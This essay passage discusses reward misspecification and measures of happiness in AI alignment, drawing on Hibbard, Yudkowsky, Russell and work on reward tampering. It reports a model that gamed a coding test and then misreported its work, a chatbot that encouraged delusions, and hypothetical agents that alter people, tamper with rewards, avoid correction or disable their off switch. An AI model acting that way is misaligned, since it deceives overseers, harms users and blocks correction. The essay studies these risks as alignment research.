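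A further reply explained why the robot might learn a goal other than the smile. A young robot can't yet work out how your smile leads you to press the reward button, but it can quickly learn that certain things tend to come before a reward. By the time it understands the button, its early habits have a long record of success. A new strategy that earned ten times as much reward would replace them, but one that earned only 10% more might not be tried often enough to do so. The robot could settle on pursuing whatever usually makes you smile, which could be something very odd.

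Turner's argument concerns training methods in which reward only adjusts the network, and it is weaker for systems that also use reward as information. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network with a memory that sees its past rewards and learns to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the experimenter secretly swaps the levers, the network picks the wrong one a few times and then abruptly switches, without any further training. It has learned to look for reward, and a care robot that could see its own smile count might learn the same thing. So might a planner that predicts its future score, which is close to what Hibbard wanted to build.

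A language model that has read thousands of stories about AI and smiles may recognise that it is in a similar situation. Someone has suggested that it might then press the reward button, as the AI in such a story does, and have that behaviour reinforced. But knowing about reward needn't make a model want it, just as people who learn that their brains run on reward seldom decide to care about nothing else.

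### Mink

Yudkowsky himself now gives little weight to the idea that a machine would want exactly what earned its reward. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, which a fictional company, Galvanic, trains to delight users so that they keep paying higher monthly fees. Mink then becomes much more intelligent, develops preferences and somehow gets the power to satisfy them. How it uses that power depends on how complicated the relationship between its training and its preferences is. The book compares each case to something evolution did to animals.

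| How far the goal departs from the training | Comparison | What Mink wants |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | People still eat meat as their ancestors did, but from factory farms | Delighted users, kept on drugs or bred for cheerfulness in cheap cages |
| A little | People want sex but use birth control | Synthetic conversation partners that never get sad |
| Moderately | People enjoy sucralose, which tastes sweet but gives no energy | Strings of nonsense that suit its internal workings |
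| A great deal | Peacocks evolved huge tails that make it harder to escape predators | Angry, frustrated conversations |

Mink's preference for anger comes from extra training on conversations that ended with users buying a $500-a-month plan, though the book doesn't explain how. The nonsense has more basis in fact. A language model converts each piece of a word into a list of thousands of numbers, and in early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins looked for pieces whose numbers were unlike all the rest. They found several, including a stranger's internet username. When they asked a model to repeat one of them, it spelled out that nothing was fair in this world of madness. Ordinary users never type these pieces, so ordinary training doesn't correct the response. This is evidence that networks can respond strangely to inputs that training hasn't covered, but not that any of those inputs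 would become a goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that none of these cases is a prediction, and that they don't know whether systems based on language models could get that far. They claim that the result would be complicated, and that two runs of the same training might produce different preferences. A reviewer writing as jdp, in *jdp reviews IABIED* (the book's initials), praised them for dropping the paperclip image. They argue instead that an AI would have a set of favourite things to fill the world with, and that people as they are now probably wouldn't be among them.

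The book's first case is Hibbard's problem, in which Mink's preferences match what the measure of delight rewards, so a better measure might help. It would help much less in the other three cases, where Mink's preferences already differ from what the measure rewards. An engineer with a perfect definition of a happy person could still end up with a machine that prefers something else.

Turner and Yudkowsky both doubt that a reward for smiles would produce a machine devoted to smiles, and both expect odd preferences. They disagree about whether these preferences would become goals that the machine pursues at everyone else's expense. In the discussion under *A review of Nina Panickssery's review*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery, who had read a review of the book but not yet the book itself, argued against this. She said that engineers train current models on many examples and in many environments,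 each with its own reward, so there is no single master reward for a model to absorb or distort. She called it simplistic to assume that AI will eventually act like a perfect player in a game, ruthlessly pursuing one strange goal. She also expected progress to be gradual enough for warnings to appear. The reviewer replied that companies have good reasons to train for consistent pursuit of goals, because an assistant that can finish long tasks is worth more.

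Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers vague theory and lengthy parables instead of evidence. This criticism is largely fair for the Mink chapter. Its comparisons with sucralose and peacocks show that a training process can produce preferences nobody would have guessed, but they can't show how often this happens in neural networks, which learn by a different method.

The book does mention real behaviour. In early 2025, users found that a version of Anthropic's Claude cheated at programming. Asked to write code to identify untrusted functions, and given a few examples, it wrote code that identified only those examples and said the job was done. When users pointed this out, it apologised and did the same thing again where it was harder to spot. *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, in the book's online supplement, adds that ChatGPT seems to understand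 that psychotic people should take their medication and sleep regularly, yet it has talked such people out of taking their medication and encouraged their delusions.

Both cases are good evidence for Yudkowsky's 2008 reply to Legg, that a model can have the right knowledge and act against it. They are much weaker evidence for Mink, because habits of passing tests and agreeing with users would explain them equally well, and Turner's account predicts such habits. A model's good behavior isn't much evidence against Mink either, since the book says that strange preferences wouldn't cause trouble until the model was powerful enough to invent new options. The claim that two runs of the same training can end in different preferences is easier to test. Researchers could train many small models in the same way, offer each one choices that never came up in training, and see whether they choose alike.

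## Would a better measure of happiness solve the problem?

Even if engineers could make a machine pursue exactly the goal they gave it, which Soares considers most of the difficulty, they would still have to choose the goal. Smiles are a crude choice. People's answers to questions about their lives, brain signals, or one day a direct reading of pleasure might be better. A measure can fail because it tracks happiness badly in ordinary life, or because it tracks happiness well only until a machine starts raising the measure's score.

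### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the common belief that happy people smile and smiling people are happy, and for similar beliefs about anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. It calls an expression reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they rarely make it otherwise.

Faces are not very reliable signs of emotion. An analysis that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants found that people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes, and in no more than 25% for any single emotion. Nobody knows how often people make the face without the feeling, because most studies don't report it. The value of a smile as evidence depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a patient is happy half the time and smiles in 19% of her happy moments. If she also smiles in 5% of her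 other moments, there is a 79% chance that she is happy when she smiles. If she smiles politely in 15% of them, the chance is 56%, only slightly higher than the 50% chance that she is happy at any given moment.

Psychologists long regarded the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. But in two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. An AI rewarded for Duchenne smiles could therefore raise its score by giving people an audience, even if they were no happier.

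Other researchers find more information in faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. Happiness is also among the easier emotions to see. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, it was one of only three emotions, out of 13, that the actors portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. Software can do well too. In one of the two groups in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, the software's happiness score and its estimate of how pleasant people felt each had a correlation of 0.87 with people's own reports. In the other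 group, the correlation for pleasantness was only 0.46.

Good software would still miss some kinds of happiness. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and describe occasions when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight of these emotions, including elation. Nine others, including interest and determination, didn't significantly involve smiling, and five, including admiration, had no specific facial action. The analysis adjusted for how common each movement was overall, so people may well have smiled while describing something interesting, but no more than usual. A robot that maximised smiles would therefore tend to promote elation over interest, and would have little reason to let a patient read a good novel undisturbed.

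Locked-in syndrome, a more extreme case, usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves a person conscious but paralysed and unable to speak. In its classic form, patients communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their lives from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before their paralysis. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 rated themselves at 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

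These figures probably make the patients look happier than they were. If everyone who gave no usable answer was unhappy, the share of happy patients falls from 72% to 28%. Helpers also relayed the answers, which may have discouraged complaints. Some patients had recovered some speech or movement, so not every face was still. But even at 28%, 47 people called themselves happy, and a smile counter would miss any of them who couldn't move their faces. It would also miss suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those hadn't told clinical staff about it. Carers and relatives can also be wrong. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that they tend to assume a worse quality of life than patients describe.

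Partly for these reasons, the European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. *Recital 44*, on the European Commission's site, explains that expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person, and that the systems are intrusive and could lead to unfair treatment of people who have less power than an employer or a school. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

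The reasons for the ban apply to more cases than the ban covers. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that a company may still read its customers' emotions under the ban. *Recital 18*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also leaves software that merely detects a smile out of the Act's definition of emotion recognition, unless someone uses the smile to infer a feeling. A hospital robot that earned points for smiles and inferred nothing from them would seem to fall outside the definition, although it is the kind of machine that worried Yudkowsky.

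### What people say about their lives

Survey researchers mainly ask people either how they feel now or felt yesterday, or how they judge their lives as a whole. The psychologist Hadley Cantril devised a well-known question of the second kind, which asks people to imagine a ladder. The bottom rung, 0, is the worst possible life for them and the top rung, 10, is the best, and they name the rung they are standing on. The two approaches can give different results. For example, the parent of a newborn might report a miserable night but place their life at rung 9.

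Mood may affect how people judge their lives. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people they telephoned on rainy days were less satisfied with their lives than those called on sunny days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, apparently because people then took their gloom into account. The result became famous, but in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable effect of the weather in the answers of more than a million Americans.

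The order of the questions has a better-documented effect. The economist Angus Deaton studied a large daily survey of Americans around the 2008 financial crisis and found that asking about politics just before the ladder question lowered answers by more than the worst of the crisis did. Researchers can deal with this by always asking the questions in the same order. A machine that conducted its own interviews and was rewarded for high answers would have an incentive to find the order that produced the highest ones.

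The answer also depends on the best and worst lives a person has in mind. If we could measure how good her life was, her place on the ladder would be roughly:

score = 10 × (life − worst) / (best − worst)

Suppose a woman rates her life from 0 to 10, where 0 is the worst life she can imagine and 10 is the best. If her life is worth 60, and the worst and best lives she can imagine are worth 0 and 100, she answers 6. If she meets some very rich people and now imagines a best life worth 150, she answers 4. If she instead nurses a dying friend and now imagines a worst life worth −100, she answers 8. Her own life is worth 60 throughout, so a machine could raise her score by lowering her hopes or frightening her, without improving her life.

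Bruno and colleagues chose their scale to limit this problem. Severely ill people may judge their lives by what they think possible for someone in their condition, so the researchers fixed both ends of the scale to each patient's own memories. But people with paraplegia may remember the past as happier than other people do, which would lower their present scores.

Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites a study that surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, in which nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life. This supports adaptation, though the comparison leaves out patients who died before the second survey.

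A high rating can also conflict with the same person's wishes. Only half of the patients who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the ratings harder to interpret. Someone can be content with her life and still not want doctors to prolong it, but a machine that pursued only the rating would have no reason to respect her decision about resuscitation.

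### Signals from the brain

A measure taken from the brain would avoid polite smiles and awkward questions, but it would need to pick out the right signal. This is difficult because, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), the brain has separate but overlapping systems for *wanting* something and for *liking* it. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, is necessary for wanting but not for liking.

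Several experiments separate wanting from enjoyment. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine cells, enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do. Drugs that block dopamine reduce the desire for cocaine but not the pleasure of taking it. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of enjoying it. Wanting can even come before enjoyment. When researchers depleted rats of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats' brains showed a strong wanting response to an intensely salty taste that they had never enjoyed.

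Researchers judge whether a rat likes something by watching its face. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. The brain measure of pleasure therefore rests partly on facial expressions, although these are simpler than a social smile and harder to fake. Another problem is that single cells in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain, can carry signals for liking, wanting and learning at different moments. A sensor that recorded only how active such a cell was could not tell which signal it was carrying.

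Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients' brains in the 1950s, long before anyone drew this distinction. He later gave some patients buttons that let them stimulate their own brains. One young man pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath described him as euphoric.

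The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach later reread these reports and doubted that the electrodes had produced much pleasure. Patients said little about enjoyment. Stimulation made the young man want to press the button again and want sex. Another patient told Heath that the feeling was good, but that he was pressing frantically because he seemed to be building up to an orgasm that never came. Berridge and Kringelbach's interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because it depends on a few old case notes.

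If they are right, Bostrom's AI that puts electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres could leave people desperate for the next pulse instead of blissful, yet still get a perfect score if the score counted button presses. People's ordinary choices have the same weakness as a measure, since they record what people want, which may not be what they will enjoy. Alignment researchers still rely heavily on choices. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on giving AI human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

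### The experience machine

Better neuroscience could eventually solve the measurement problem. But even if a sensor could read liking correctly in any brain, and no machine could fool it, whether engineers should tell an AI to maximise the reading would depend on whether pleasure is all that makes a life good.

Nozick used the experience machine to argue that happiness is not all that matters to us. In his thought experiment, scientists could stimulate your brain so that you thought you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Every two years you would come out to choose your next two years of experiences, which you would believe were real once you were back inside. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things and not just feel as though we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not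 make.

Muehlhauser uses a harsher version, in which scientists give you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life and launch you into deep space so that nobody can interfere. He reports that most people decline. He also cites the evidence on wanting and liking to show that people pursue things besides pleasure. They do, but that doesn't show that those things are good for them. Addicts want drugs that they no longer enjoy, and this isn't evidence that the drugs improve their lives.

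Hedonists argue that people refuse the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the lives they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment, asking students to suppose that their lives so far had been a simulation and to say whether they would leave it. If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, nearly all of them should have left, but about half preferred to stay. The result weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't vindicate hedonism, because the other half were willing to give up a familiar life for a real one.

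One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay said he would accept a machine that could simulate a whole world with him in charge. Another thought that what people say they would do is nearly worthless, given how many can't stop playing *World of Warcraft*, and that if the machine existed, the streets would be empty because people would be using it. He also suggested that evolution may have made us value pleasures with real causes more highly, since animals satisfied by daydreams would not have survived. A hedonist can accept this explanation and treat the preference for reality as a useful instinct, like a fear of heights, which doesn't make a safe balcony bad.

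Philosophers have argued about this for fifty years, but the choice would be much more serious for engineers. A person who refuses the machine loses only some pleasure, but engineers who gave a powerful AI the goal of maximising pleasure would be choosing for everyone, including the people who would refuse.

### Living well

Hibbard's answer was to aim at a better kind of happiness. In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list where Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued, objected that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that there is a form of happiness "that is not drug-induced ecstasy". He was relying on psychologists' distinction between *hedonic* well-being, which is pleasure and the absence of pain, and *eudaimonic* well-being, which is living fully and well, from *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a flourishing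 life.

Powell answered that a machine could just as easily find the "satisfaction centers" and switch those on. Hibbard replied much as he had to Yudkowsky in 2003, saying that people recognise a satisfied life by things like love, friends, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine would learn to do the same. Powell still thought something was missing. He would not stimulate anyone's brain against their will because he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas the machine's only goal was to make them happy. Hibbard answered that people express their emotions partly through what they say and their whole way of life.

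This is a much better goal than smiles or pleasure, and it excludes the patient on heroin, but it is far from a measure of happiness. If a machine counts friendship, work and conversation as signs of a satisfied mind, it still has a reason to produce their appearance in the easiest way, for instance by giving people artificial friends who never tire of them and pointless jobs that feel important. If it values friendship and work themselves, its makers have to specify what real friendship is and how to weigh it against work. Any good thing they leave out is at risk, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts.

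In his 2005 paper, Hibbard played down this choice by writing that psychologists disagree about the best definition of well-being but are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction. Many who study eudaimonia deny this. They think that a person's growth, independence and relationships matter in their own right, and that someone could be satisfied while lacking all three. Hibbard was open to giving the machine other human motives, such as gratitude and guilt, though he thought that most of his own morality came from concern for other people's happiness.

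### The best moment, repeated

Another objection applies even if the pleasure is real and hedonism is nearly right. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had almost all of our values but lacked boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. He thought such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time.

The reason is easy to see in the arithmetic. Suppose a machine adds up how good each moment of a life feels:

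total = u(x₁) + u(x₂) + u(x₃) + …

Each x is one moment's experience, and u is how good it feels. The machine can maximize the total by maximizing each term. If one experience has the highest u and the machine can produce it at any time, the total is largest when every moment is that experience. Suppose the best minute of your life scores 10 and a good, varied day averages 6 a minute. The varied day totals 8,640, while a day spent repeating the best minute totals 14,400. Hibbard wanted machines to give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, but that doesn't help, because it changes the weight on each term and not which experience makes the term largest.

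People would get bored. If each repetition felt a tenth less pleasant than the one before, the machine would soon do better by offering something else. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay argued for this reason that a device without variety couldn't deliver the greatest pleasure. But a machine that could alter brains directly might remove boredom or erase the memory of each repetition, and it would then have no use for variety. Another commenter reported that long periods of euphoria had not grown less pleasant for them.

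Measuring satisfaction with a whole life doesn't avoid the problem. Judging your life takes only a moment, and a machine could hold you in the moment when you judge it perfect. To prevent this, the score has to depend on how the moments fit together, so that learning to play the piano counts for more than an endless sense of having just learned. Engineers could try giving credit for each new experience, but a machine might then repeat the same party a billion times, changing only the wallpaper. They would have to decide which differences matter, which again depends on what makes a life good.

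### Accepting bliss

Some people think engineered bliss would be a fine outcome. Pearce, whose earlier work influenced Hibbard, gives the most developed argument in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017). He argues that better societies and more wealth can't make us much happier, because each person tends to return to a partly inherited level of well-being. He wants to raise that level by changing our genes. His model is the few people who are extremely happy nearly all the time but still respond to events, and who tend to be energetic and creative.

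Pearce proposes "gradients" of bliss, in which a bad day feels superb and a good day feels better still. He prefers this to wiring everyone for constant pleasure, because people with electrodes in their brains would not want to raise children, and someone who felt equally wonderful whatever happened would get no warning that their hand was on a hot stove. With gradients, people could still learn, choose and love, so his future avoids most of Nozick's objections and the frozen moment.

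Pearce's reasons for wanting feelings to vary are practical, and a powerful AI could remove them. Robots could raise children and keep people from touching hot stoves. Pearce acknowledges that his dismissal of constant bliss "may be too quick", since machines might one day do everything unpleasant or mundane while people enjoy uniform ecstasy. An AI that maximised pleasure would favour constant bliss, because holding everyone at 10 produces more pleasure than letting feelings vary between 8 and 10 with an average of 9.

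Pearce also claims that direct brain stimulation is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. Much of the evidence comes from animals that keep pressing levers, which is evidence that they still want the stimulation, but not that they still like it.

If nobody knows whether hedonism is true, a mixed goal looks safer. Suppose a world of varied, happy lives contains 60% as much pleasure as one of constant bliss. A hedonist would lose 40% of what she values in the varied world, while someone who values love and discovery would lose nearly everything in the blissful one. But a determined hedonist would dispute the 60%. A human body uses about 100 watts and its brain about 20, so a machine that kept only brains alive could support five times as many people on the same power, and perhaps hundreds of times as many if pleasure needs only a small part of the brain. By that estimate, the varied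 world might lose 99% of the possible pleasure.

Pearce doesn't take the argument that far. He thinks abolishing suffering is urgent but maximising happiness isn't, and he would rather increase intelligence along with happiness until we understand what we are doing. People could follow his advice by raising their well-being a little at a time and stopping if they disliked the result. An AI whose only goal was the greatest possible pleasure would have a reason to prevent them from stopping.

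## Can an AI be kept from changing people to suit the measure?

In September 2012 Hibbard withdrew his original proposal, which had first appeared in the VisFiles column. His short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), admits that a machine built to the plan would raise its score by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. This was not the reason Yudkowsky had given for rejecting the plan, and Hibbard added that his admission made the argument about tiny smiling faces moot.

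Yudkowsky expected the machine to count things that aren't happy people. In the error Hibbard accepted, the machine correctly counts a real woman as sincerely satisfied, but she is satisfied because the machine altered her.

The smiley-face objection may still apply. The design that replaced the 2001 plan uses learned models of people to evaluate futures nobody has seen, and such a model could misjudge a strange future much as a recogniser could misjudge a strange face.

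### Asking the earlier self

The replacement appeared in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 conference paper that won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, whose guidelines he had criticized nine years earlier. The paper starts from a circular problem. Only a powerful machine could learn what people value, but a powerful machine is safe only if it has already learned this. Hibbard proposed splitting the machine into one agent that learns and another that acts.

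The learner watches the world and looks for the computer program that best explains everything it has observed, including the people. It gives each candidate program a score:

P(observations | program) × 4^(−length of the program in bits)

Each extra bit in a program divides its score by four, so a program one bit longer must explain the observations more than four times as well to score higher. Something must talk to people so the learner can find out how they respond, and Hibbard gives this job to many separate AIs of human-level ability. Each talks to only one person, so none can build up a picture of the whole society.

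Hibbard proves that the learner will report its best program accurately and do nothing else. The learner has all its observations before it reports, so nothing about the report can improve its score. The proof doesn't cover the AIs that talk with people, which he assumes are safe. No one could run the search as he describes it, because it tries every program up to a certain length.

The acting agent then uses the program to predict the results of its actions, and it scores each predicted future by questioning the modelled people. In the first version of the formula, the person who answers is the one living in that future. Hibbard writes person d's judgment as u_d(z′), a number between 0 and 1, where z′ is the predicted history of the world up to that point. He saw that this would repeat the error in his 2001 plan, because the agent could raise the number by changing the person.

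So he replaced u_d(z′) with u_d(z0), the same person's judgment at z0, before the agent had acted. To get it, the agent runs the program twice, stopping once at z0 and once at z′. The person as she was at z0 then explores the world at z′ through an interactive simulation, by sight and sound, and says how good it is.

The agent also consults a fixed list of the people alive when it starts work, which removes any incentive to create new people who are easier to please. Before averaging the answers, it passes each one through a curve, f, that rises quickly at first and then flattens. Hibbard doesn't choose a particular curve, but f(u) = 1.5u − 0.5u² would qualify. With that curve, raising a miserable person from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to her term in the average, while raising a contented person from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065, so the agent has about twice as much reason to help the miserable one.

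### What each rule chooses

Suppose a woman in hospital rates her life at 0.4. The machine can treat her illness and bring her family to visit, at a cost of 10, which would raise her rating to 0.7. Or it can alter her brain, at a cost of 1, so that she rates the same life at 1.0.

| Plan | Cost | Score from the woman as she will be | Score from the woman as she was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
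| Improve her life | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alter her brain | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 or less |

A machine that relies on how the woman would rate her life afterward alters her, even if the two plans cost the same. If it relies instead on how she rates each future beforehand, it improves her life, because she sees the same illness and the same empty room in the altered future and gives it 0.4 again, or less if the surgery horrifies her.

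With ten such patients and a budget of 10, the machine that uses the later patients' answers operates on all ten and gets an average of 1.0. The repaired machine can help only one within that budget, so its average is 0.43. A hospital that compared the two machines by surveying patients afterwards would buy the one that operated on everyone.

The repaired rule lets the machine change people, but only if the change appeals to them as they are now. If the woman is depressed and wants treatment, her present self may rate the future in which she has recovered at 0.8, and the machine will treat her.

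### Where the repair weakens

People are often wrong about what they will come to value, yet the repair lets their present opinion decide. Hibbard recognized this problem in his later book, asking whether we would want people's prejudices from past centuries to run the world today. A baseline also records whatever people happened to think when it was taken. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that systems that learn moral preferences usually rely on a single session of questions, although people's answers may change over time.

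The fixed list also has a drawback, because anyone born after the agent starts work matters only as far as people on the list care about her when they score the future. Most parents would care about their grandchildren, but it is hard to say how much they would care about strangers living two hundred years from now.

The repair also depends on the modelled people answering as the real ones would. Hibbard was optimistic about this because software that learned languages from huge samples of text had overtaken software built on linguists' rules. But the agent searches for the future that the modelled people rate highest, so it will tend to find one they overrate. Hibbard acknowledged that his modelled people only see and hear a future and don't live in it. Someone who has never had children, for example, might notice the sleepless nights but not understand why parents put up with them.

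*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a good model of a person is also useful for manipulating that person. It describes the danger of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. Hibbard called his own design "intrusive and manipulative", though he thought any superhuman AI would probably be both.

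Hibbard admitted that he could not prove his agent would avoid all unintended behaviour, and relied on nearly everyone hating the idea of human extinction. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) had argued about this earlier that year in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, that many would prefer human extinction to the status quo if it involved little suffering, and that it isn't obvious who counts as human. He also listed futures that people would survive but hate, such as lying on the ground with altered brains and intravenous drips. If the models are accurate, Hibbard's repair deals with that last case, because people today would give it a very low score. It offers much less protection against a future that looks pleasant but lacks something nobody thinks to check.

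The most serious problem comes from the obvious cure for frozen values, which is to update the baseline. Hibbard was undecided about this in 2012, but by the time of the book he had concluded that the agent must regularly relearn what people value. Suppose it takes a new baseline every January. What it does to the woman in December depends on how it plans:

- If it adds up all the scores it expects to receive, it alters her in December. She becomes the new baseline in January and gives it 1.0 every year from then on, so the incentive that Hibbard removed has come back.
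- If it judges every future year by the woman as she is now, but foresees that a different woman will direct it after January, it has a reason to stop her changing her mind or to avoid the update.
- If it judges by the woman as she is now and plans as though no update were coming, it has neither reason.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares different kinds of agent in a small grid world. The agent should collect diamonds, but its settings reward rocks until it meets a user who corrects them. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the settings so that both count, then collects both. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future corrections when planning doesn't avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

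The agent that ignores updates therefore looks safest, but it may spend months on a project that it will have to undo after the next update. It also has little reason to avoid changing the woman in ways she doesn't notice or mind, and whoever she is in January becomes the new standard. After twenty such years, she could hold views that would have appalled her at the start, even though she never objected to any single step.

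### A machine that doesn't know what we want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sets out three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them mainly from how people behave.

A machine that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a care robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of doing a patient 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing her 20 units of harm. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is −2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and lets her switch it off when she objects, the expected value is 6. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by asking, and might disable the switch because, as Russell points out, it couldn't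 carry out the plan once switched off.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that the robot's best choice depends on both its own uncertainty and the person's rationality. In the example, asking is worth 14p − 8 if the patient judges the plan correctly with probability p, so the robot does better to do nothing if she is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

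Russell's robot has no reason to sedate the patient to stop her reaching for the switch if it treats her preferences as a fixed fact about her. Altering her would change what she says but not the preferences the robot is trying to satisfy, so it would only make her words less reliable evidence of them. This is an advantage over Hibbard's 2001 machine.

It depends, though, on the designers telling the robot what counts as evidence, because the robot can never check its guesses against her true preferences. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that she wants permanent sedation, and she says yes to more while sedated. If the robot knows that sedated people nearly always say yes, its estimate stays at 5%. If it assumes that people say what they mean 95% of the time, its estimate jumps to 50%. "Reward Tampering Problems" makes the same point about this research's common assumption that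 people act more or less rationally, which fails for people the machine has tampered with. It adds that a machine with an incentive to learn what someone wants might interrogate them by force.

Preferences also change, so there is no single fixed fact to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) credits Russell's approach with deferring to human correction, but objects that the machine still optimises against a fixed model of what people want, with uncertainty added. Such a machine can be unsure which preferences a woman has and still assume that they are settled.

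Hibbard sees Russell's book as a vindication of his own design. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), he matches each of Russell's three principles to a feature of that design. He wholeheartedly agrees with Russell's warning against the temptation to use AI to engineer people's preferences, but leaves open how people today would score a future in which their own values had changed. His solution depends on the answer, because those scores determine which changes the machine will make.

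### Which self should decide?

Russell later helped to write *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which describes a man, Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI scores each moment by how Bob feels at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than it would get by leaving him alone. Over a longer period, the influence scores even higher.

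Hibbard's repair scores everything by the original Bob, which gives the right answer here. But if somebody else converts Bob before the AI meets him, the AI will treat the converted Bob as the original. It will keep him converted, and convert him again if he drifts back to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining may not fix it, because a converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories each time anyone checks.

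A person's original self can even favour changes that make them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI gives him the motivation he lacked, and he becomes a poet and hates it. An AI that follows the earlier Derek's preferences would keep him writing. Hibbard's design would at least show the earlier Derek how miserable he becomes, but he might still want to be a poet, because his ambition never depended on being happy.

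Another option is to make the machine short-sighted. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests having users rate individual actions instead of their overall satisfaction. An action could still change what users want, but the machine would not be rewarded if that change made them more satisfied later. The drawback is that some bad influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that is rewarded for later results has a reason to avoid it.

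Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change her so that later moments score well |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | It locks in her first values, as with Bob, or pursues an ambition she regrets, as with Derek |
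| The people she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her grow beyond that |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| Every self she could become, each compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

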